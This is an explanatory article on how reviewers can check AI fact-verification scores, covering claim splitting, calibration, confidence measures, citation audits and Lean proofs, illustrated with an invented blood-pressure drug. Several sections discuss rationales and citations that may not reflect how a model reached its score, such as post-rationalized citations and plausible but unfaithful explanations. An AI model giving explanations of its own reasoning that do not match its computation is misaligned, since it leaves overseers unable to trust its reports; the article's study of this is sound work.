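# What a Human Reviewer Can Check in an AI System's Scored Output

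## What a scored output shows and what can be checked about it

A verification system is an AI system that checks a statement, an answer or a document and returns a score or verdict on it. People use such systems mainly on text written by language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. These models make mistakes in fluent prose, and they produce far more text than anyone can check by hand. The score usually comes with other material, which may include a list of the separate statements in the text, a source for each, a short justification and a stored log. The score and this material together make up the scored output. Each part is evidence about something different, so even a careful reviewer can reach a badly wrong conclusion by treating one part as proof of another.

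### From text to score

Most of these systems follow the same pipeline, which *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes. One component splits the text into claims, which are single statements that can each be true or false. A search component looks for evidence on each claim, for example in Wikipedia or on the web. A verifier then uses that evidence to label the claim, and a last step combines the labels into a judgment on the whole text. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) already used this pattern in *FActScore*, which split machine-written biographies into short "atomic facts", checked each against Wikipedia and took the share of supported facts as the score. Among the later checkers that *ElementCheck* (2026) summarises, SAFE runs web searches for every fact, and VeriScore extracts only claims that can be verified. Yu (2026), in *EAVer*, trains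 a single agent to do every step. The agent groups related claims, uses its confidence to decide whether to search, and reuses evidence from one claim when it judges another. This reduces the number of searches, but some claims are judged without one.

How the system divides the text affects what a score means. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a commercial checker that compares an answer with a set of reference texts. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from documents found by a search.) The checker treats each sentence as one claim and gives no credit to a sentence that is only partly right. The documentation's example is a sentence saying that Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1975, which has the right names but the wrong year. Min and colleagues' method would split the same sentence into smaller facts and credit the ones about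 the founders. The Google service also skips sentences such as "Here is what I found" and flags them as needing no check, so a reviewer who sees a sentence without a citation has to look at the flag before concluding that the sentence failed.

The scoring is usually done by a judge model, a language model that scores or compares texts. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on all the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It therefore generates both the score and the explanation one token at a time.

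A model computes long lists of numbers, layer by layer, as it turns text into probabilities. These intermediate results, called internal activations, do not appear in the output. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the makers of many leading systems do not share them with outsiders.

A trust score is a number, usually from 0 to 1, meant to indicate how likely a claim or answer is to be correct. A system can have the judge model write the score as text, or it can take the score from the model's token probabilities. For example, *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (2026) describes a prompt with a claim, some evidence and three lettered options (supported, refuted, not enough information). The score is the probability that the model gives to an option's letter as the next token, so it is available before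 the model writes any explanation.

Explanations come as a rationale, the short justification that a judge model gives with its score, or as a reasoning trace, the longer step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer or score. A rationale written after the score cannot have contributed to it, because none of the rationale's tokens existed yet. Reasons written before the score can influence it, because they are part of the text from which the model computes it. Nwadike and colleagues explain that written steps help because a single pass through the model allows only a limited depth of computation, and the steps let the model store partial results and build on them. But the text also contains the claim and the evidence, and the score may depend directly on those and hardly at all on the reasons.

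Many systems also keep an audit log, a stored record of the inputs, model version, steps, outputs and human actions behind a decision.

### Five claims about a medicine

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about zelmorin, an invented tablet for high blood pressure. A verification system splits the chatbot's answer into five claims, looks them up in the package leaflet and returns the following.

| Claim | Cited passage | Reason | Score |
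|---|---|---|---|
| Zelmorin lowers blood pressure. | "Zelmorin lowers blood pressure in adults." | The leaflet confirms the effect. | 0.97 |
| The usual starting dose is 5 mg once a day. | "Adults start with 5 mg once daily." | The leaflet gives the same dose. | 0.91 |
| You can take it with or without food. | "Swallow the tablet with a glass of water." | The leaflet mentions no restriction on food. | 0.88 |
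| Grapefruit juice strengthens its effect. | "Grapefruit juice strengthens several medicines of this type." | The passage covers the group, not this medicine. | 0.62 |
| It is safe during pregnancy. | "Few pregnant women have taken zelmorin." | Limited experience does not establish safety. | 0.35 |

A single score for the whole answer would depend on how the system combines these numbers. Their average is 0.75. Counting every claim above 0.5 as supported gives four out of five, or 0.80. Multiplying them gives about 0.17, which would be the chance that the whole answer is right if the scores were true probabilities and the claims were independent. Min and colleagues explicitly assume that every fact has equal weight, but a pregnant patient would not weigh these claims equally.

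A reviewer with this table in hand can ask five questions, and each calls for its own kind of evidence:

1. Does the source support the claim? The reviewer needs the source.
2. Is the score calibrated? This takes many past cases with known answers.
3. Do the stated reasons, taken at face value, justify the score? The text alone is enough.
4. Did those reasons produce the score? This takes experiments on the model.
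5. Is the record complete and unaltered? This takes an independent record to compare it with.

### Support, truth and calibration

A source supports a claim if it shows the claim to be true. The dose of zelmorin is easy to check, since anyone with the leaflet open can see that it matches. The claim about food also has a citation, but the cited passage is about water. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026), a specification for AI records by two developers of a system built on it, stresses that naming a source does not establish that the source supports a particular statement. A link to the right passage makes the check quicker, but somebody still has to do it. *JudgmentLens* (2026), which presents a tool that links AI explanations of Chinese court judgments to the original text, cautions that such links do not guarantee a correct interpretation.

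Support also doesn't establish that a claim is true, because the leaflet may be out of date or wrong. Min and colleagues defined their score relative to a chosen source because they think truthfulness should depend on a source that users consider reliable. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, assesses support and truth separately for each claim. Its auditing agent reports in one field whether the record of the tested agent's work supports the claim, and in another whether the claim is factually verified. The raw output uses the label "supported" in both fields, so a reviewer who reads the label without the field name can easily mistake one property for the other.

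Even a clearly named score can mislead. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of medical claim checking, instructs a model to give three numbers: how directly a passage supports the claim, how strongly the evidence justifies it, and how confident the model is in its own assessment. The instructions specify that this last number is not confidence that the claim is true. For example, a judge model could report 0.95 confidence in its assessment that the leaflet fails to establish that zelmorin is safe in pregnancy. A hurried reader who saw only the 0.95 would take it as strong support for the drug's safety.

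Checking the grapefruit claim alone cannot show whether 0.62 is the right score, because the claim is either true or false. Scores are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that about 90% of claims scored 0.9 are true. Calibration is a property of a scoring system over many claims, and a reviewer can judge it only from past cases in which someone established the answers independently of the system. Those cases also have to resemble the present one, since a system whose scores are well calibrated for film trivia may be far off on medicines. Some scores are not meant to be calibrated. Google Cloud describes its overall score as loosely approximating the share of claims that the reference texts support, which is different from a probability of truth.

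### Reasons that justify a score and reasons that produced it

Anyone can assess the reasons in the table as arguments. The one about pregnancy is sound, because limited experience does not establish safety. The one about food is poor, because the lack of any mention of food is weak support for a score of 0.88, and a reviewer can object to it without knowing anything about the model. Nwadike and colleagues call this kind of soundness "validity" in reasoning traces. The steps of a valid trace are correct and fit with one another and with the conclusion.

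Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasons reflect the computation that produced the score. In the dose example, "The leaflet gives the same dose" is true, relevant and a good reason for a high score. But the judge model may have given 0.91 because the claim resembles many dosing statements in its training text, and it might have given the same score without the leaflet. The table would look the same either way. The difference would show only with another medicine, if its leaflet departed from the familiar pattern and the score stayed high anyway.

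*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) set out the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness for language technology. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper illustrates the difference with a system in which a separate component writes the explanations, having learned from explanations that people wrote. This training pushes the component towards text that people find convincing, but does not tie that text to how the system reached its decision.

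In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that writing both the score and the rationale puts a judge model in a better position to explain the score. They argue that a language model generates an explanation by the same process as any other output, without access to information about how it reached its prediction. Developers also optimise these models to write coherent and helpful text, so an explanation can be plausible regardless of how the model computed the score.

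An explanation can help people make better decisions without accurately describing what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains each output by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the output in the right cases and make better decisions, even though the highlights give a false account of what the model relied on. Better decisions therefore show that plausible explanations tend to accompany correct outputs, but not whether those explanations are faithful to the model.

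Jacovi and Goldberg therefore conclude that human judgment of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness. A person who could see whether the explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They worry most about readers who assume that the two match. For example, a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached that prediction.

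An explanation can also carry accurate information about a model without making sense to a reader. In a natural language autoencoder, one component turns a model's activations into words and another rebuilds the activations from those words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the possibility that the words become a private code, which carries the information perfectly but is gibberish to a reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a faithful explanation can accompany an incorrect prediction, so the weak reason about food may be an accurate account of a bad inference. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu that likewise distinguishes describing how a model decided from supplying a correct argument for the answer.

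Any explanation that a person can read only approximates the model's computation, so it loses information and, for some inputs, will deviate from what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and to ask for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use. The degree is hard to measure because nobody can observe the decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that researchers have to use proxies, such as changing the input or the reasons and checking whether the output changes, and that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

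### Two meanings of "faithful"

Research on summaries and citations often uses "faithful" in another sense. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence machine summaries of news articles and counted any part of a summary that the article does not support as unfaithful. Faithfulness in this sense depends on whether the source supports the text, not on how the model produced the text or whether it is true. One of their examples is a summary that correctly places a London mayoral election in 2016, a year the article does not mention. Researchers in this field use terms loosely; *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) lists faithfulness, factual errors and factual consistency among the terms they have used for the same phenomenon.

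Both senses have been applied to citations. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note that earlier work used "answer faithfulness" to mean that a cited document supports a statement. They call this correctness, and they reserve "citation faithfulness" for citations that reflect how the model arrived at the answer. In their example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the same output by answering from what it learned in training and then attaching a document that agrees, which they call post-rationalization.

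Under their formal definition, however, a faithful citation must point to a document that the system retrieved, that supports the statement, and that had a causal effect on it. A citation to a document that influenced the model but doesn't support the statement is therefore not faithful. For a reviewer, it is more practical to use "support" for a statement's relation to a source and "faithfulness" for its relation to the computation. A reviewer can determine from the zelmorin leaflet whether a claim has support, but not whether the judge model used the leaflet.

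### The record behind the score

All these checks assume that the reviewer has a complete record of what happened. The zelmorin table could omit a sixth claim that scored 0.10, or come from a second run after somebody disliked the first. *ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for AI in clinical coordination, divides every log entry into an envelope and a payload. The envelope establishes that the entry is authentic and in the correct order. An auditor reads the payload, which holds the context the system had, the action it proposed, the critique of that proposal and the action that followed. An intact envelope doesn't show whether anything was left out of the payload. To detect a missing claim or a discarded run, a reviewer needs something outside the log, such as the chatbot's original answer or another party's count of the requests.

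Ozturk and Aydiner point out that a log may be complete, carry a valid signature and pass an outside check, and still record a false answer. They also observe that people need different things from the same output. An analyst deciding whether to rely on a claim, challenge it or escalate it needs the source first. An auditor wants to reconstruct what the system did without privileged access to the vendor, perhaps long after the leaflet and the model have both changed, so the record must include the versions that were in use at the time.

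## Claim scores compared with human labels

Errors in a claim score can come from the extractor, which splits the text into claims, or from the scorer, which assigns each claim a number. People can check both by doing the same work by hand and comparing the results.

### Extracting the claims

The extractor is usually a language model, and extractors differ widely in how finely they split a text. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* reports an average of 22.92 claims per item for *FActScore*'s method run with a small Llama model, 8.14 for its own extractor, and 1.66 for one called DyDecomp.

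On some of the paper's test sets, a sentence counts as supported only if every claim taken from it does, so the number of claims affects the verdict. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of one another. A fully correct text would then fail 34% of the time if split into 8 claims and 69% of the time if split into 23.

A claim has no obviously right size. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Splitting this finely yields the claim that France has a population of 64.5 million, without the date or the exclusion, so a verifier may compare it with the wrong statistic. If the extractor keeps the sentence whole, a wrong year makes the whole claim false. The paper's method keeps a core fact and attaches the date and the exclusion as separate units, so a wrong year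 makes only one of the three units false.

Liu and colleagues compared the resulting scores with human labels on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. Across five judge models, including Qwen3.5-397B and GPT-OSS-120B, the correlation was between 0.89 and 0.91, and the average difference from the human score was about 0.08. This is good agreement on whole biographies but weaker evidence about any single claim, because a wrongly accepted claim and a wrongly rejected one cancel out in the total.

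Two manual checks suggest that current extractors rarely misstate a text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) extracted claims with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two of the researchers read 410 claims from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer. Another 13 were accurate but could not be understood without the surrounding text, and the extractor missed three claims.

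*VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) is a checker for answers to veterinary questions. The researchers examined 120 text segments, most about a sentence long, and found problems in 11. Five had claims that shifted the meaning slightly, three had not been split fully into claims, two left a word such as "it" unexplained, and one produced uninformative claims. They found no invented or omitted claims. When they corrected the 11 segments by hand and reran the scoring, their scores moved by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged across all 120.

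Both samples are small, and both teams were checking their own systems. Kartáč and colleagues also cite earlier work on medical answers that found worse results. In that work, *FActScore* produced many redundant, incomplete or invented claims, and two later extractors often left claims out.

Omissions are the hardest of these errors for a reviewer to catch, because a dropped claim leaves no row in the table. A study with human labels can miss them too. In *GANDR* (2026), a tool that audits AI answers to legal questions, the annotators labelled claims that the tool had already extracted. According to the paper, this procedure cannot detect claims that the extractor dropped, so the tool's true detection rate may be lower than measured.

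### Four ways to score a claim

**Entailment from a source.** A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. The system retrieves a passage, and a judge model or a smaller trained classifier estimates whether it entails the claim. Of the four methods, only this one gives the reviewer a passage to read.

How closely such a scorer agrees with people depends heavily on the model. Kartáč and colleagues had three veterinary annotators, at least one of them a practitioner with three or more years of experience, label each of 4,986 claims. They measured agreement as a rank correlation, which is 1 when the judge model and the experts put the claims in the same order. It was 0.78 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 0.75 for GPT-5.6 Sol and only 0.40 for the small open model Nemotron 3 Nano. The experts were generally stricter than the models about what counts as support,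 and the worst models were too lenient. But the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so no judge model could have matched all of them.

Checks in other fields gave similar results. In *Structurally-bounded Agentic Graph Exploration for Evidence-Grounded Scholarly DeepSearch* (2026), a tool for searching research papers agreed with the majority of experts on 84.0% of the sampled links between claims and sources. In *GANDR*, two annotators with legal training labelled 148 claims without seeing the tool's verdicts. They found problems in about 80% of the claims the tool flagged, and the tool flagged 87.5% of the claims they found problematic. The sample contained equal numbers of each of the tool's four verdicts, three of which are warnings, so three quarters of the sampled claims carried warnings. In ordinary use, a tool may pass most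 claims. Errors among the passed claims would then make up more of the total, and the tool could catch a smaller share of them all.

Some systems have the language model write out the excerpt shown to the reviewer, so the excerpt may be fabricated. Kartáč and colleagues compared such excerpts with the cited articles and found that 93% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's matched word for word, compared with 42% of Mistral Small 4's. Most of the mismatches were formatting differences or fair paraphrases, but an automatic classifier labeled more than 14% of Mistral Small 4's excerpts as fabricated. The classifier was right 89% of the time in a check by hand. A reviewer should therefore search for the excerpt in the source before relying on it.

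**Agreement across resampled answers.** A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The system asks the question again several times and measures how consistently the claim comes back. For a claim *s* and *m* new answers *y₁* to *yₘ*, Bouchard and colleagues give the score as an average:

c(s) = (1/m) × [e(y₁, s) + e(y₂, s) + … + e(yₘ, s)]

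Here e(y, s) is a small classifier's estimate of the probability that answer *y* entails claim *s*. Suppose a system asks about zelmorin ten more times. Six answers clearly mention the grapefruit effect and get 1.0 each, two hint at it and get 0.1 each, and two leave it out and get 0. The score is 6.2 divided by 10, or 0.62.

This calculation does not use the leaflet. The score is low for a true claim that the model rarely mentions and high for a false claim that it repeats in every answer. A reviewer can read the other answers if the system saved them, but they come from the same model and are not evidence about the medicine.

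To get a **stated confidence**, the system asks the model how likely the claim is to be true, and the model writes a number or a phrase such as "almost certain". This works with any model and takes little computation. A reviewer can inspect only the model's answer and the wording of the request.

**Token probabilities.** A reviewer usually doesn't see the token probabilities behind a score, and often the system's operator can't get them either. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, Anthropic did not provide them for any Claude model, and OpenAI did not provide them for its reasoning models when reasoning was on.

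The probabilities a model assigns to its verdicts may be useless even when they are available. When Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini return its verdicts in JSON, a structured format that programs can read, the probability of the verdict exceeded 0.999 on at least 99.4% of the items. This is probably because the model had already written out its analysis, which left little doubt about the verdict that would follow. If so, the probability measures how well the verdict follows from the analysis, which may be wrong.

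### Measuring calibration

A reviewer needs many claims, perhaps a hundred, to test whether scores are calibrated. Suppose a system scored 100 claims at 0.9, and people found that 82 of them were true. The standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation in the share of true claims, is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 100, or 0.03. The observed share of 0.82 is therefore about 2.7 standard errors below 0.9. A calibrated system would produce a share this low in only about one in a hundred such samples, so the scores are probably too high. If eight of ten claims were true, the standard error would be about 0.095, and the shortfall of 0.1 would be very weak evidence of miscalibration.

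This calculation assumes that the claims are independent. Claims from the same answer often aren't. For example, a model that confuses two people with the same name gets several facts wrong together, so a hundred claims from five answers are much weaker evidence than one claim from each of a hundred answers.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, extends the comparison to all the scores that a system gives. The evaluator sorts the claims into bins by score, for example 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0. In each bin *b* the evaluator takes the difference between the average score *s_b* and the share of true claims *a_b*, ignoring the sign, and then averages these differences, weighted by the number of claims *n_b* in each bin out of *N* in total:

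ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − s_b|

If a test includes the 100 claims above and 50 claims scored 0.6, of which 33 are true, the two gaps are 0.08 and 0.06. The ECE is then about 0.073, where zero would be perfect.

Scores with a low ECE can still be uninformative. If 80% of claims are true, a system that gives every claim 0.8 has an ECE of zero but does not help find the false ones. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

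### Calibration by scorer and by length of claim

Bouchard and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison of these scores. They asked five models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick) to each write 500 short biographies and answer 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each question, they collected an original answer and ten resampled ones. They split each original answer into about five sentences and, separately, into about 25 claims, then scored the sentences and the claims in many ways.

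Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than a person, produced their truth labels by comparing each claim or sentence with the Wikipedia article on the subject. As a check, GPT-4o regraded a sample and agreed on 89% to 92% of the claims and 82% to 85% of the sentences. This agreement makes it less likely that the labels reflect a quirk of one model, but both models could make the same mistake. Disagreement of around 10% is also about as large as the lowest calibration errors in the study, so small differences between scorers deserve little weight.

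The table gives the range of ECE over the five models, and lower is better.

| Scorer | Claims, biographies | Claims, science and geography | Sentences, biographies | Sentences, science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled answers entail it | 0.10–0.15 | 0.14–0.17 | 0.13–0.17 | 0.15–0.22 |
| Resampled answers don't contradict it | 0.16–0.61 | 0.21–0.25 | 0.41–0.55 | 0.38–0.48 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.09–0.23 | 0.06–0.28 | 0.28–0.48 | 0.26–0.49 |
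| Same answer when asked about it directly | 0.32–0.44 | 0.28–0.47 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.12–0.17 |
| PageRank | 0.63–0.78 | 0.67–0.73 | not applicable | not applicable |

The averaging formula given earlier, in the top row, was the steadiest, but its scores were still typically 10 to 17 points away from the share of true claims. A score of 0.9 from it therefore doesn't mean a 90% chance that the claim is true. The scorer in the second row counts an answer that never mentions a claim as agreeing with it, because the answer doesn't contradict it, and this pushes scores up.

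Most scorers did worse on sentences than on claims. By the study's labels, 65% to 79% of claims were correct but only 35% to 58% of sentences, because one wrong detail makes a whole sentence incorrect. Stated confidence did not fall correspondingly, and its error on biographies was at most 0.23 for claims but reached 0.48 for sentences.

The scorer that asks about the content directly was the exception. It turns the claim into a question, asks the model that question several times and checks whether the answers are identical. It fails on small claims because many of the questions have several right answers. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of Katherine Ryan, a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer. The claim that Ryan was an actor leads to the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", and a model that answers "comedian" one time and "writer" the next looks unsure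 even though both answers are right. The full sentence leads to a question about all of Ryan's professions, which has one complete answer.

PageRank is the clearest example of a score that ranks claims well but isn't a probability. It links claims and resampled answers in a network and scores each claim by its position. The scores across the whole network add up to 1, so each claim's score is tiny and very poorly calibrated. Yet its AUROC on the biographies was between 0.69 and 0.77, close to the averaging formula's 0.72 to 0.79. A developer could use PageRank to sort claims, but a reviewer who read a score of 0.02 as a probability would be badly misled.

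Cut-offs don't carry over between scorers either. Bouchard and colleagues tuned a threshold for separating true from false on one set of questions and applied it to another. For claims, with the same scorer, performance barely dropped. When they moved a threshold from one sentence scorer to another, a combined measure of precision and recall fell from 0.63 to 0.40 in one case. A policy such as "We reject everything below 0.7" is therefore meaningful only if it names the scorer. Guaranteeing an error rate above the cut-off requires the conformal methods described in the next section.

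Removing the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies still raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%. The researchers warn that the filtered text also looks more confident, which may lead readers to trust the remaining errors more, so their software keeps the removed claims and their scores available. Another limitation is that they chose science and geography topics with the longest Wikipedia articles. Models probably know these topics better than obscure ones, where a reviewer most needs a reliable score.

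### What a model's stated confidence tracks

Studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about how useful a model's self-reported confidence is. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. Agreement with three resampled answers did much worse, at 0.765 and 0.790.

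This is because resampling changes the wording but often leaves the misconception in place. DeepSeek Flash gave nine wrong answers, and for four of them all three new answers repeated the mistake. The same happened with two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight errors. With so few errors per model, the AUROCs could easily be quite different on another set of questions.

Meyer and colleagues also kept the answers fixed and changed only how they asked for a confidence rating afterwards. In one version they asked for the probability of being right on a scale from 0 to 100, and in another they asked for the probability of being wrong. The ratings moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. When a reviewer sees a claim just above or below a cut-off, its position may be an effect of the prompt.

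The study shows why human labels matter. Automatic matching against the reference answers had marked four of DeepSeek Flash's correct answers as wrong. In one case, the reference answer was "James Hazell" and the model wrote "Hazell". Such errors make a correct answer with high confidence look like overconfidence. In a second test, on 100 claims from biographies, Claude Sonnet 5 labelled 20 claims as contradicted by Wikipedia, and human reviewers overturned 15 of those labels. The remaining five claims had an average confidence of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for supported claims, so the false claims scored lower but still looked fairly safe.

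Results are less favorable on harder questions. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a multiple-choice question and rate their confidence. Later, the models saw their answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know", a choice they had not been told about when they gave the rating. The experiment tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B without its reasoning mode on two sets of questions, for eight combinations of model and question set.

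Ratings on a worded scale barely separated right from wrong answers, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.65. They predicted the later choice better in every combination, with AUROCs 0.05 to 0.26 higher. The probabilities of the answer tokens separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.80 and predicted the choice about equally well. Stated confidence thus seems to measure mainly how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

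The rating would predict the model's choice better than it predicts correctness even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness to which the model applied a cut-off when choosing. To rule out this simpler explanation, Kumaran statistically removed whatever the rating had in common with the token probabilities. What was left still predicted the choice but predicted correctness hardly better than chance. The gap also appeared in four reasoning models, including Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

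Differences in question difficulty probably explain much of the conflict between the two studies. Meyer and colleagues' models got more than 90% of the trivia right, while Kumaran's non-reasoning models got between 29% and 65% of their questions right. In both studies, the models rated their own answers. Either result would need testing before it is applied to a judge model that rates another system's claim with a passage to consult.

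Token probabilities are not a general solution because they are often missing or stuck near 1. On three public test sets, the verdict probabilities that Qi and colleagues collected from GPT-4.1-mini had AUROCs of 0.37, 0.52 and 0.51, which is no better than guessing. On an internal check of whether a text contained an attribution, they reached 0.91. For judge models that write out an analysis, Qi and colleagues instead computed confidence from that analysis, using features such as the share of steps that agree with the verdict and the share of quotations that occur in the source. This raised the AUROCs to between 0.72 and 0.91. A reviewer can check both of these features by hand. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, can also predict its errors, but only someone with access to the model can use them.

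Confidence scores that combine signals can also be poorly calibrated. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) defines the confidence in a claim as α × (share of resampled answers that contain it) + (1 − α) × (the model's own check of it), where α is a weight between 0 and 1 tuned for each model. With GPT-4o, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.006 on ordinary trivia, which is almost perfect, but 0.412 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions.

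The two figures use opposite extremes of the formula, with α set to 1 for the trivia and 0 for the misconceptions. On the misconceptions, GPT-4o stated false claims fluently and then confirmed them when it checked itself. Having a second model cross-examine the answer lowered the ECE to 0.112. On the trivia, the scores matched the frequencies almost exactly but were still poor at picking out the false claims, with an AUROC of only 0.623.

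### Combining the scores of several claims

The five zelmorin scores average 0.746. If the scores are calibrated, the expected number of true claims is 3.73 out of five, whether or not the claims are independent.

If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is the product of their scores, 0.17. If they aren't, the chance could be anything from 0 to 0.35, the lowest score, because all five can't be true more often than the least likely one is. The mean of 0.746 doesn't show this range, which should matter to a patient who intends to rely on the whole answer.

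Bouchard and colleagues compared ways of combining claim scores and found that the mean correlated best with the share of correct claims in an answer. This is unsurprising, since that share is itself a mean. Using the minimum instead lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. The researchers accept that the minimum may be better where a single unsupported claim could do serious damage.

Another approach, from Kartáč and colleagues, weights each claim by the harm it could cause if wrong. A judge model rates that harm from 1 to 5, and the claim's weight is the rating raised to the power 2.426. The score is 1 minus the unsupported claims' share of the total weight. They chose the exponent so that claims rated 5 carry half the total weight when all five ratings are equally common.

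Suppose the claims about zelmorin are rated 1 for blood pressure, 2 for food, 3 for grapefruit, 4 for dose and 5 for pregnancy, and the system finds support for all but the pregnancy claim. Counting the claims equally gives a score of 0.80. The weighted score is 0.50, which seems much closer to what a pregnant patient needs to know. But weighting requires another judgment that people can dispute. The veterinary annotators agreed less about harm (0.46) than about support (0.62).

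### Audits of the sources that assistants cite

Several audits have checked whether the sources cited by assistants the public already uses support what the assistants wrote. In an early one, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

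Later audits concentrated on news. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) compared eight AI search engines and concluded that all were bad at citing news. In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published a much larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about current affairs.

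According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had serious problems with sourcing. EBU (2025) adds that 20% had major problems with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst by a wide margin. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with less than 25% for each of the others. It also reports that the share of answers to questions about BBC news with significant problems fell from 51% in a February 2025 study to 37% in the new one.

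The most recent figure is for Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which one claim in nine had no support in the cited sources. How far to trust this figure depends on who labelled the claims. Journalists did the labelling for the EBU, whereas a judge model would add its own errors, like those Meyer and colleagues had to correct by hand.

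The one-in-nine figure is a share of claims and the 45% figure is a share of answers, so they can't be compared directly. If one claim in nine fails and an answer contains five independent claims, the chance that at least one of them fails is about 45%. The two studies also used different assistants, questions and standards, so comparing them doesn't show whether citations improved in the year between them. The failure rate has very likely fallen since 2023, but the fall is hard to measure for the same reason.

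Even a careful reader can have trouble finding a bad citation in a long research report written by an AI system. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors through a system in which one AI agent searches, another writes notes, and a third turns the notes into a report. In one case, a note cited an OECD survey for the claim that public pension reserve funds put about 9% of their portfolios into infrastructure. The figure came from other documents, and the survey did not support it. The final report repeated the note accurately, so checking the report against the notes found nothing wrong. Only comparing the note with the survey revealed the error.

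## Guarantees from proofs and from statistics

Comparing scores with human labels shows how well a system did in the past. In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) survey 121 works on formal methods in fact-checking. They want each verdict to come with a "warrant", a separate statement of what the system guarantees and on what grounds, that someone else can check. Without one, they argue, a confident mistake looks just like a correct answer.

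A computer-checked proof is a warrant in the full sense. Conformal filtering, which removes low-scoring claims and gives a statistical guarantee about the rest, is a borderline case in the survey. Neither requires a reviewer to believe what a model writes about its own reasoning.

### Proofs that a small program checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from fixed rules. Lean's chief architect notes that the kernel is small and that anyone can export a proof and check it independently (*Lean*, de Moura, 2026).

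Suppose that zelmorin comes in 5 mg tablets, that the leaflet sets a daily maximum of 10 mg, and that a chatbot tells a patient that up to two tablets a day stay within the maximum. In Lean, this could be:

```lean
theorem within_maximum (tablets : Nat) (h : tablets ≤ 2) :
    5 * tablets ≤ 10 := by
  omega
```

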